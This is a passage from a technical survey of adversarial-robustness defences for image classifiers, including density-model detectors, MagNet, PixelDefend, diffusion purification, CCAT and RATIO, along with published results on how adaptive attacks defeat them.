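ACET and OpenMax change how a classifier responds to unfamiliar inputs. Other defences train a separate model of what real pictures look like and use it to check or repair each input before the classifier labels it.

Meng and Chen (2017) make the strongest case for this approach in *MagNet*. They give two reasons why a classifier mislabels an input. The input may be far from the data manifold, where the classifier should refuse to label it but can't, or just off the manifold, where the classifier generalises poorly. A good model of the manifold would solve both problems, because it could reject distant inputs, such as static, and move nearby ones, such as the altered panda, back to where the classifier would label them correctly. The model also trains only on real pictures, so it isn't tied to any particular attack.

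Defences that model the data itself catch small perturbations only if perturbed photographs lie off the data manifold, a trained model can measure that they do, and an attacker can't find a perturbation that avoids detection.

### Scoring how likely an image is

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured how probable perturbed pictures are. They used a PixelCNN, a network that builds up the probability of an image one pixel value at a time:

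p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The model computes an image's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its values, each given all the values before it. The defence then ranks a new image's probability among those of the N training images. If T of these are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images and T = 499, the p-value is about 1%, low enough to be suspicious.

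The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to CIFAR-10 pictures after adversarial perturbations of up to 8 of the 255 steps, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. This supports the claim that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold. But random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, and an undefended classifier still labelled 87% of those noisy pictures correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. A low probability therefore shows that a picture's fine detail is unusual, but doesn't show that its label is wrong. Song, Nowozin and colleagues also found that the model easily detected changes that made an image less probable, but not changes that made it more probable.

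A density model should score static very badly, since its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, but it can't be relied on to reject every unfamiliar image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. They showed that one version of Glow, a common type of density model, would do this whatever parameter values it learned. They concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs that resemble the training data, and suggested that the models capture low-level statistics more than content.

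An input can be unlike the real data and still have a high density. Suppose that real inputs have 1,000 values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly all of them lie at a distance of about 32 from the all-zero input. That input is unlike any of them, yet its density is about 10²¹⁷ times that of a typical real input, so a threshold that rejects low densities would accept it. The same effect could plausibly give high densities to the almost entirely black fooling images from the SPOOF search, because a mostly uniform picture is easy to predict pixel by pixel. Nalisnick and colleagues note that other scores from the same kind of model can detect unfamiliar inputs, so the problem lies in relying on raw likelihood.

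### Measuring distance inside the network

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels. For each class c, they computed the average feature vector μ_c of the training images, along with a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary around these averages. The score for an image with features f(x) is

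M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where real images vary little. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4 and another 0.01. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds 25. The full method computes a score at several layers and learns a weight for each.

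The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the middle column, the researchers tuned the detector on the same kind of input it was tested on. For the last column, they tuned it only on examples from the fast gradient sign method.

| Input | Tuned on the same kind | Tuned on fast gradient sign only |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.999 | 0.999 |
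| Iterated version of the same attack | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool, which steps across the nearest boundary | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.958 | 0.939 |

These are strong results for a single score, but every attack targeted only the classifier. Song, Sehwag and colleagues later attacked the detector and an ordinary classifier together, and their perturbed photographs nearly always got past both. The detector still rejected plain noise.

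Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. They first used attacks that ignored the detector, then attacks that targeted it. The table shows five of the detectors, with changes measured by the L2 norm.

| What the detector used | Attack that ignored it | Attack that targeted it |
|---|---|---|
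| An extra class for perturbed digits | Caught 98.5% | Always succeeded; average change rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A second network reading inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of real pictures | Evaded it completely; average change rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Rarely used directions in pixel space | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it |
| Density of features in the last hidden layer | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | On digits, average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
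| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; on CIFAR-10 the change was five times larger but still invisible |

The detector based on rarely used directions shows how misleading an off-manifold signal can be. On MNIST, perturbed digits differed sharply from real ones in directions where real digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero because MNIST's makers centred each digit in a larger frame. Ordinary attacks changed these pixels needlessly, but an attacker can leave them alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border.

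The feature-density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even without an attack designed for it. In 80% of cases, the perturbed picture got a *higher* density than the original. This can happen because the detector compares an image with training images of the predicted class, and a perturbation towards "truck" can move the features well inside the region that real trucks occupy. To evade the detector on digits, Carlini and Wagner minimised

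‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier loss + max(−log density(x′) − m, 0))

where m is the median of −log density over the training set. The last term reaches zero once the perturbed digit looks at least as typical as the median training digit. The changes became large enough for people to start noticing them, so this detector did help on MNIST.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner evaded another detector based on internal distances without targeting it. They only made the classifier's wrong predictions more confident. The detector then passed 97% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures as normal, compared with 98% of real ones.

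### Rebuilding the image

MagNet follows the two-part argument most directly. It uses an autoencoder to make a copy ae(x) of each image x, and rejects the image if the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ is large. Otherwise, it passes the copy to the classifier instead of the original. It also checks how much the classifier's probabilities differ between x and ae(x), since copying may remove a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values.

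MagNet uses an autoencoder trained on digits. The autoencoder copies static badly, so MagNet should reject static. It copies a perturbed digit with little error, so the digit passes, but the copy should no longer contain the perturbation. When the attacker did not know about the defence, MagNet was more than 99% accurate on MNIST against nine of ten attacks. This figure counts a refusal as correct for any artificial input, including a perturbed digit that people can easily read.

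Meng and Chen reported the main weakness themselves. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, and when they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the combination, it succeeded every time. They argued that no defence could be expected to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, and proposed choosing at random among several autoencoders. This raised accuracy from 0 to 80% against an attacker who didn't know which one was in use.

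*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) had already reported this weakness. An autoencoder could clean up perturbed digits, but the autoencoder and classifier together were vulnerable to even smaller changes than before. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet despite its random selection, using only slightly larger changes. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reported that MagNet was also less effective against attacks that limit the sum of the pixel changes, even when the attacker did not know about the defence.

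In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, MagNet resisted attacks that started from noise on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, possibly because an autoencoder good enough to copy varied photographs also copies other inputs well.

### Replacing the image with a plausible one

Purification defences replace every input with a more plausible version, so they never have to decide whether it is suspicious. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image near the input:

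maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

It solves this approximately, choosing the most probable permitted value for each pixel in turn. On CIFAR-10, with ε_defend set to 16 steps, it raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 0 to 46% under the strongest attack tested at a budget of 8 steps, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92% to 85%.

The limit of 16 steps per pixel also means that a fooling example made of static is still static after purification, and the classifier must still label it. A much larger limit would do more harm than good, because the purifier would turn every input into nearly the same image, the most probable one under its model of the data.

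*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) sets no limit on how much the defence can change an image. It trains a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. To classify x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖ and labels G(z) instead. A perturbed 4 should become a clean 4. But static also becomes the nearest digit the generator can draw, and the classifier may label that digit with complete confidence, so the defence can make a fooling example more convincing. A designer could catch this by checking how far G(z) is from x, but that adds a detector with a threshold that an attacker can target.

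Song, Nowozin and colleagues thought an attack through PixelDefend would be difficult, partly because gradients almost vanished on their way back through the purifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They ran the purifier normally to get the label, but computed the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, which is a fair approximation because a purifier is meant to make only small changes. The attack cut accuracy to 9%, from the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported.

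One attack on Defense-GAN searched the generator's own outputs for an image that was close to a real digit but that the classifier mislabelled. It always found one, with changes only about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect purifier would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. The real Defense-GAN projects images onto the generator's outputs imprecisely, which often spoiled the attack by accident. A BPDA attack on the actual system still reduced its accuracy to 55%.

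### Diffusion purification

More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To purify an image, the defence adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. *NADD* (2026) notes that designers often keep the amount of added noise low to preserve the picture, which limits protection against strong attacks.

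The more noise a purifier adds, the more purification resembles generating a new picture. Diffusion models are designed to turn static into pictures of things like dogs or trucks, so a purifier that runs for long enough on a fooling example made of static is likely to produce a plausible member of some class. The classifier would label the new picture correctly, but that label would not describe the original input.

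These purifiers work well against attackers who target only the classifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) used AutoAttack to make ImageNet adversarial examples for a fixed ResNet-50, and found that DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, restored much of the lost accuracy.

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test against an informed attacker. The added randomness changes the gradient on every run, so the attacker has to average over many slow runs. BPDA's shortcut, which assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged, also works poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that a diffusion purifier noticeably changes even clean images. The same study found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth or redirect perturbations, which leaves an attacker something to exploit.

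A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) makes the general point that a defence is not robust just because its gradients are hard to compute. According to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), attacks that take the purifier into account have lowered the robustness figures reported for diffusion purification. The paper also tested JPEG compression, a simpler method, on images of web-shop pages given to an AI agent. Accuracy was 40% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

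### Why a good model of the data is not enough

Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), found adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold. They also confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave it, which happens because nothing in the attack's objective keeps them on it.

The clearest demonstration uses artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart points from two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. A perfect detector only has to measure a point's distance from the centre.

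Suppose the points have 500 coordinates and a classifier uses only the first 250. It computes their length, which is usually about 0.71 for the inner sphere and 0.92 for the outer one, and sets its threshold halfway, at 0.813. This rule is right more than 99.9% of the time. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to attack such a classifier without leaving the manifold:

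1. Take a point on the outer sphere and shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses, here from a length of 0.92 to 0.81.
2. Stretch the ignored coordinates from 0.92 to about 1.02, so that the total length is 1.3 again.

The point has moved by about 0.15, half the gap between the spheres. It is still exactly on the outer sphere, so the perfect detector accepts it, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner sphere.

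Using all the coordinates would fix this rule, but in any high-dimensional space of this kind, even a low error rate puts errors close to typical points. If a classifier mislabels just 0.1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the geometry of spheres guarantees that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.14, while two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart. However, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a robust classifier for the two spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and concludes that this geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

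On-manifold examples are also easier to explain than ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to them is closely related to accuracy on new data, so a better classifier should have fewer of them. For photographs, the more immediate problem is that nobody knows the true manifold, so a defence has to use a learned approximation. An attacker only needs to find an input that both the approximation and the classifier get wrong.

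Song, Nowozin and colleagues expected it to be difficult to fool both the PixelCNN and the classifier, because they had trained the two separately. The direction that makes an image more probable should have little to do with the direction that changes its label. But the attacker only needs to avoid making the image much less probable. Over a small region where both scores change roughly linearly, the attacker can follow the classifier's gradient after removing the part that affects the detector. If the two gradients have a correlation of 0.1, this keeps √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of the effect on the label for the same L2 budget. With 3,072 pixel values to adjust, a detector that is nearly independent of the classifier barely restricts the attacker. Real density models are far from linear, which makes this attack harder to carry out but doesn't remove the directions it relies on.

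### Is detecting a perturbation easier than undoing it?

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than labelling perturbed images correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, detection can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as correct classification can.

Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255. This means that it labels a real image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of that image within 8/255. Anyone could use it to build a classifier, with no reject option, that is robust at 4/255:

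1. Run the detector on the perturbed image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within 4/255 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, and every label the detector gives within that distance is correct. Error-correcting codes work the same way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

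Tramèr used this to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis results, for example, imply at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, where the best classifier Tramèr tested reached 59%. Even the leading network of April 2026 reached 73.7%, at the smaller budget of 8/255. Unless their designers had made a breakthrough without noticing it, these simple detectors would fail against stronger attacks, and many of them did.

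The proof does not rule out robust detection. The search in step 2 is impractically slow, so the result would be weaker evidence against robust detectors if slow classifiers could be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they can, because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power. Detecting perturbations twice as large as a classifier can withstand is also a real gain. On CIFAR-10, one method with a mathematical guarantee correctly labelled 39% of images at 4/255, and a guaranteed detector achieved 37% at 8/255, almost exactly as the theory predicts.

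The argument depends on a nearby original with a correct label, which a fooling example doesn't have. A detector that rejects all static, and everything close to it, could not be turned into a robust classifier of photographs in this way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that defending against fooling examples is comparably hard.

### Classifiers built from generative models

The best evidence for modelling the data comes from systems that classify with the generative model itself. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) introduced analysis by synthesis (ABS), which models what each of the ten digits looks like and chooses the digit whose model best explains the input. Since the label depends on how well a whole digit fits, a few faint changes should not alter it.

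ABS did well against both threats. The smallest perturbations that fooled it were large under every norm tested, and they tended to make sense to people, for example by making one digit look more like another. ABS was also not confident about unrecognisable images, while an ordinary network and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network were. This is a counterexample to the idea that a defence can handle only one of the two threats, but only on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner had found that several defences look far better on handwritten digits than on photographs. Gradients are also hard to compute through ABS, which can make it look more robust than it is.

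Diffusion models can apply the same idea to photographs. A diffusion classifier adds noise to the image, has the model predict that noise once for each possible class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. Averaging over many noise samples makes the comparison more reliable but slower. Like a softmax, the classifier compares the classes only with one another. Some class will always have the smallest error, even for an image of static, so the classifier also needs a limit on that error. Setting this limit brings back the difficulties of likelihood scores.

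Training a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features, as in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), takes less compute. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found such features only partly robust, but using them to guide adversarial training improved results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The same paper notes that the competitive networks on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. So far, models of the data have helped most against small perturbations by supplying features and extra images for training.

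## Can one defence cover both threats?

A defence that covers both threats has to meet four requirements at the same time:

1. Give a perturbed photograph its right label, or at worst refuse it.
2. Refuse fooling examples, however the attacker made them.
3. Refuse pictures from outside its classes, such as a bedroom shown to an animal classifier, even after an attacker has perturbed them.
4. Label nearly all ordinary pictures without refusing.

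These requirements don't contradict each other, since a network could in principle be confident about images close to real photographs and unsure about all others. The third requirement is harder to meet, because an unfamiliar photograph can look much like a familiar one.

### Confidence that fades with distance

Ordinary adversarial training asks for full confidence right up to the edge of the budget and sets no target beyond it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this is why adversarial examples often turn up just outside the budget. Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to become less sure as the perturbation grows, so that a confidence threshold can catch the attack. Each round of training has four steps:

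1. Take a batch of labelled images and leave half of them unchanged.
2. Attack the other half by searching for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest confidence: maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the largest f_k(x + δ) with k ≠ y.
3. Set the target for each attacked image to λ · (the true label) + (1 − λ) · (an even split over the K classes), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰.
4. Adjust the weights to fit both halves of the batch.

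The usual attack lowers the probability of the right label, and it can succeed by reducing the network's confidence. This doesn't work against a classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs, so the attack in step 2 searches for inputs that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

The target confidence in step 3 falls quickly as the image changes. With ten classes, the right label should get 100% on an unaltered image, 64% after a change of 5% of the budget, 41% after 10%, and barely more than the 10% of an even split after half the budget. The classifier can also sensibly keep giving an even split for changes beyond the budget, whereas full confidence in "cat" must become wrong once the image has changed enough.

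Stutz and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two points that lie exactly ε apart and have different labels. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to assign both labels to each point, so at best the classifier gets only the rarer point wrong. CCAT can get both right because its target at distance ε is an even split between the two labels.

After training, the threshold must accept 99% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The table compares CCAT with adversarial training that uses the same mixture of clean and attacked images and the same kind of threshold. The middle three rows give the error rate under attack among test images that have at least one accepted version within the budget. The last row uses what Stutz and colleagues call distal examples, which the attack makes by starting from random pixels and changing them within the training budget to raise the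 network's confidence.

| Test | MNIST: adversarial training | MNIST: CCAT | SVHN: adversarial training | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images, no refusals | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity attack, training budget | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity attack, larger budget | 100% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
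| L2 attack | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Distal examples accepted | 100% | 0% | 86.3% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |

The training budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets, and the larger budget was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on the others. CCAT did not use noise in training, yet it rejected every distal example. It also lost less accuracy on clean images than adversarial training did.

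Other defences in the same CIFAR-10 tests followed the usual pattern of working better against one threat than the other. The Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.4% of distal examples but had a 94.1% error rate on perturbed photographs. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a 43.5% error rate on perturbed photographs but accepted 76.2% of distal examples.

CCAT's result on distal examples does not show that it protects against all fooling examples. On CIFAR-10, the search could change each pixel by at most 0.03 from its random starting value, a limit that an attacker making a fooling example has no reason to follow.

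### A stronger attack on CCAT

In the original tests of CCAT, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks on the SVHN network, with 84 restarts in total. The best single run produced an error rate of 23.6%, while all the runs together reached 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. If separate runs against CCAT keep finding different mistakes, there are probably more to find.

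Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, used an attack that targets every wrong class in turn and keeps the most confident result. On MNIST, at the same budget of 0.3 and with a similar threshold, CCAT's error rate rose from 7.4% to 16.8%. The new figure also counts refusals of unaltered digits as errors, but those were under 2%.

They also questioned whether a classifier should be able to refuse an image without penalty. A system that refuses a slightly altered speed limit sign may need a person to step in. The next table therefore scores the same attacks in two ways. The first figure in each cell is calculated without counting any refusal of a perturbed image as an error. The second counts a refusal as an error if the change is at most 5% of the perturbation budget.

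| Defence | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.4% → 8.5% | 53.9% → 53.9% | 50.0% → 50.1% |
| CCAT | 16.8% → 92.6% | 54.7% → 100% | 72.3% → 100% |
| Chen and colleagues' method (CPR) | 3.9% → 3.9% | 44.2% → 44.2% | 43.3% → 43.3% |

CCAT fails the second test because its training target is only 64% confidence at 5% of the budget. The threshold on SVHN was about 60%, only about four points lower. The CIFAR-10 figure is somewhat theoretical, since 5% of 8/255 is less than half a step in an ordinary 8-bit image. On MNIST, however, the same share of the budget is about four steps, which an attacker could easily save in a file.

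Even when refusing to classify an input carries no penalty, ordinary adversarial training now does better than CCAT on all three datasets at the perturbation budget used in training. CCAT keeps a clear advantage on MNIST at the larger budget of 0.4, where the attack succeeded on 24.5% of digits with CCAT and 100% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, both defences failed on about 90% of images.

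*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) gives a reason why CCAT's confidence may be misleading. Training calibrates the probability of the true class, but the threshold uses the highest probability, which belongs to a different class whenever the network is wrong.

Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) starts from an adversarially trained network and refuses inputs close to its decision boundary. It labels the input, runs PGD within a small radius to try to change that label, and refuses the input if the label changes. Suppose every photograph is at least three quarters of the perturbation budget from the boundary, and the classifier refuses any input closer to the boundary than a quarter of the budget. A perturbation of up to half the budget then leaves the photograph outside the refused strip, with the right label. A larger perturbation within the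 budget can push the photograph across the boundary but not out of the strip on the other side, so the classifier refuses it if it crosses.

CPR is a sensible way to use refusal, but it offers no obvious defence against static. A fooling example deep inside the region for "lion" keeps its label under small changes, so CPR would accept it. Chen and colleagues started their attacks from test images, so their results don't show how CPR or CCAT would handle a stronger search that starts from noise.

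### Training around familiar and unfamiliar pictures

RATIO combines adversarial training with ACET, the method that lowers confidence on worst-case unfamiliar inputs. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, wrote its objective as a sum:

minimise: the average over real (x, y) of [ max over ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ εᵢ of L(y, f(z)) ] + λ · the average over unfamiliar x of [ max over ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ εₒ of L(even split, f(z)) ]

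The first term trains the classifier to give the right label near each training picture, and the second trains it to split its confidence evenly among the classes near each unfamiliar picture. The unfamiliar pictures came from a collection of 80 million small images instead of noise. For CIFAR-10, εᵢ was 0.25 or 0.5 and εₒ was 1.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, and the second row uses AutoAttack. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to have low confidence on the same unfamiliar pictures, without attacking them. JEM-0 is a joint energy-based model.

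| Test | Plain | Outlier Exposure | Adversarial training, 0.5 | ACET | JEM-0 | RATIO, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 96.2% | 96.4% | 90.8% | 94.1% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 70.4% | 52.3% | 40.5% | 70.5% |
| AUROC, unfamiliar images | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.947 | 0.750 | 0.950 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar images after an L2 attack of 1 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.574 | 0.819 | 0.146 | 0.843 |

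RATIO matches adversarial training on perturbed photographs and beats ACET on perturbed unfamiliar pictures, so here the two kinds of training help each other. ACET's 52.3% is striking because this version was never trained on attacked familiar pictures. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on attacked unfamiliar pictures stops irrelevant features from affecting the network's confidence, and that this carries over to familiar ones. The earlier version of ACET, which was trained on noise, did no better than chance at detecting perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs. Natural pictures lie much closer to the data than noise does and are probably more useful for this purpose.

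These are the best results here for both threats together, but the budgets are small. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 norm of about 1.74, over three times the 0.5 in the table. Under that L-infinity budget, RATIO was 29.2% accurate, and the version trained with the larger radius was 37.7% accurate.

The defence also works less well against images that resemble the training data. After the attack, the AUROC was 0.998 for uniform noise, 0.811 for house numbers and 0.730 for CIFAR-100 photographs. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the average AUROC fell to 0.545, and accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 81.5% to 74.4%.

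Augustin and colleagues also altered unfamiliar pictures to raise the network's confidence, using L2 budgets of up to 3. Networks trained with RATIO generally became confident only once features of the class had appeared, while adversarially trained networks became confident without them. RATIO's behaviour is what a defence against fooling examples should produce, though the researchers judged the visible features themselves rather than running a naming test.

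Training on so many unfamiliar pictures left RATIO underconfident on familiar ones. Rescaling the scores corrected most of this, but a designer would have to rescale them before choosing a threshold.

### Treating a classifier as a model of the data

The joint energy-based model takes a different route. Will Grathwohl and colleagues proposed it in 2020 in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. It uses the part of the raw scores that the softmax discards:

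log p(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − log Z

The first term is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and Z is an unknown constant that is the same for every image. Training teaches the network to label real images and to give them a higher p(x) than images it generates. The network is then both a classifier and a density model.

Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that the model "does not confidently classify nonsensical images", but Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. With JEM-0's confidence as the score, the AUROC for plain uniform noise was 0.118, so the network was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs. After an attack, the AUROC was 0.025. A detector that used p(x) instead of confidence might do better on noise, but raw likelihood has failed on unfamiliar pictures before. JEM-0 gained some resistance to perturbations, with 40.5% accuracy at an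 L2 budget of 0.5 but only 7.2% under the 8/255 attack.

### Proving that confidence stays low

All these figures depend on how hard somebody searched for inputs that fool the classifier. Certificates don't depend on a search, and they can limit the confidence around an unfamiliar image as well as guarantee the label around a familiar one. A common way to compute them is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take.

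Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a and b are both 0.5 and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If this result is one class's logit minus that of the only other class, no allowed change can raise the confidence above 69%. In a deep network, the intervals widen at each layer, so training has to keep them narrow enough to be useful.

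Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein used such bounds in 2020 to limit confidence around unfamiliar pictures. In 2022 they combined an ordinary classifier with a separate certified detector that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. The lower this probability, the closer the final answer is to an even split between the classes. With ten classes, if the certified probability is at most 0.2, the final confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

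Using a separate detector preserves the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier doesn't have to be certifiable. But the classifier still assigns the labels, so a perturbed photograph that the detector accepts can get a wrong label as easily as it could without the detector. A certificate also covers only images close to the one it was computed for, so it gives no guarantee for a pattern far from every image that anyone checked.

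Certifying the labels as well is difficult. Chen and colleagues describe a method that certifies that a classifier will either label a perturbed image correctly or put it in an extra "reject" class. They note that interval bounds make it hard to get high accuracy on clean images. Augustin and colleagues left open the problem of provably achieving everything RATIO attempts.

### Which way does the attack push?

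Many recent detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute a better familiarity score. An attacker can lower this score so that the system refuses an ordinary photograph, or raise it so that the system accepts an unfamiliar picture.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) found in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that some detectors resist one direction of attack much better than the other. PRO, for instance, perturbs each input to lower its score before judging it. This helps against an attacker who lowers the scores of familiar pictures, but it can make the detector more vulnerable to one who raises the scores of unfamiliar pictures.

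Their own method, ROSS, adds random noise to the input 25 times and scores every copy. It takes the median score, m, and the median absolute deviation, d, which measures how much the scores vary. Familiar pictures should have high, stable scores. The final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + 0.05/d)

where t is a cut-off that 95% of familiar validation pictures exceed. Suppose t is 0.6 and m is 0.8. With d = 0.02 the final score is 1.3, and with d = 0.1 it is 0.9. If m is below t, stability earns nothing, since some very unfamiliar pictures have scores that are stable but low.

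The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10. PRO and ROSS both build on fDBD, a score based on distance to the decision boundary.

| Detector | Familiar pushed down, 4/255 | Unfamiliar pushed up, 4/255 | Familiar pushed down, 8/255 | Unfamiliar pushed up, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.487 | 0.251 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| PRO | 0.724 | 0.476 | 0.541 | 0.196 |
| ROSS | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

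ROSS performs about the same in both directions, but at 8/255 it is not much better than guessing in either. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, it accepted 82% of the unfamiliar ones whose scores the attack had raised. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, its AUROCs were 0.426 and 0.447, worse than chance.

The added noise also lowers performance on unattacked pictures. With GEN, another base score, AUROC fell from 0.912 with a small amount of noise to 0.847 with the larger amount that ROSS normally uses. Running time rose by only about a fifth, because a graphics processor can score all 25 copies together.

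These attacks targeted the base score rather than the final one. Stoica and colleagues also tried a smaller attack on ROSS itself and found it weaker by about 3 AUROC points. This is only mildly reassuring, because a direct attack could start from the pictures already found by attacking the base score. Its weaker result suggests that the direct attack needed more work.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, retrained the network instead. Their method, SaGD, combines adversarial training with sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient computed there for the update. SaGD scores a picture by its distance to nearby training pictures in the network's internal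 features.

SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under PGD at 8/255. The share of unfamiliar pictures accepted under PGD shows where the improvement came from:

| Training | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 21.6% | 82.5% |
| Sharpness-aware only | 22.8% | 73.2% |
| Adversarial only | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| Both (SaGD) | 22.5% | 28.7% |

Adversarial training did nearly all the work against PGD. The sharpness-aware part mainly recovered the detection of unattacked pictures that adversarial training had cost.

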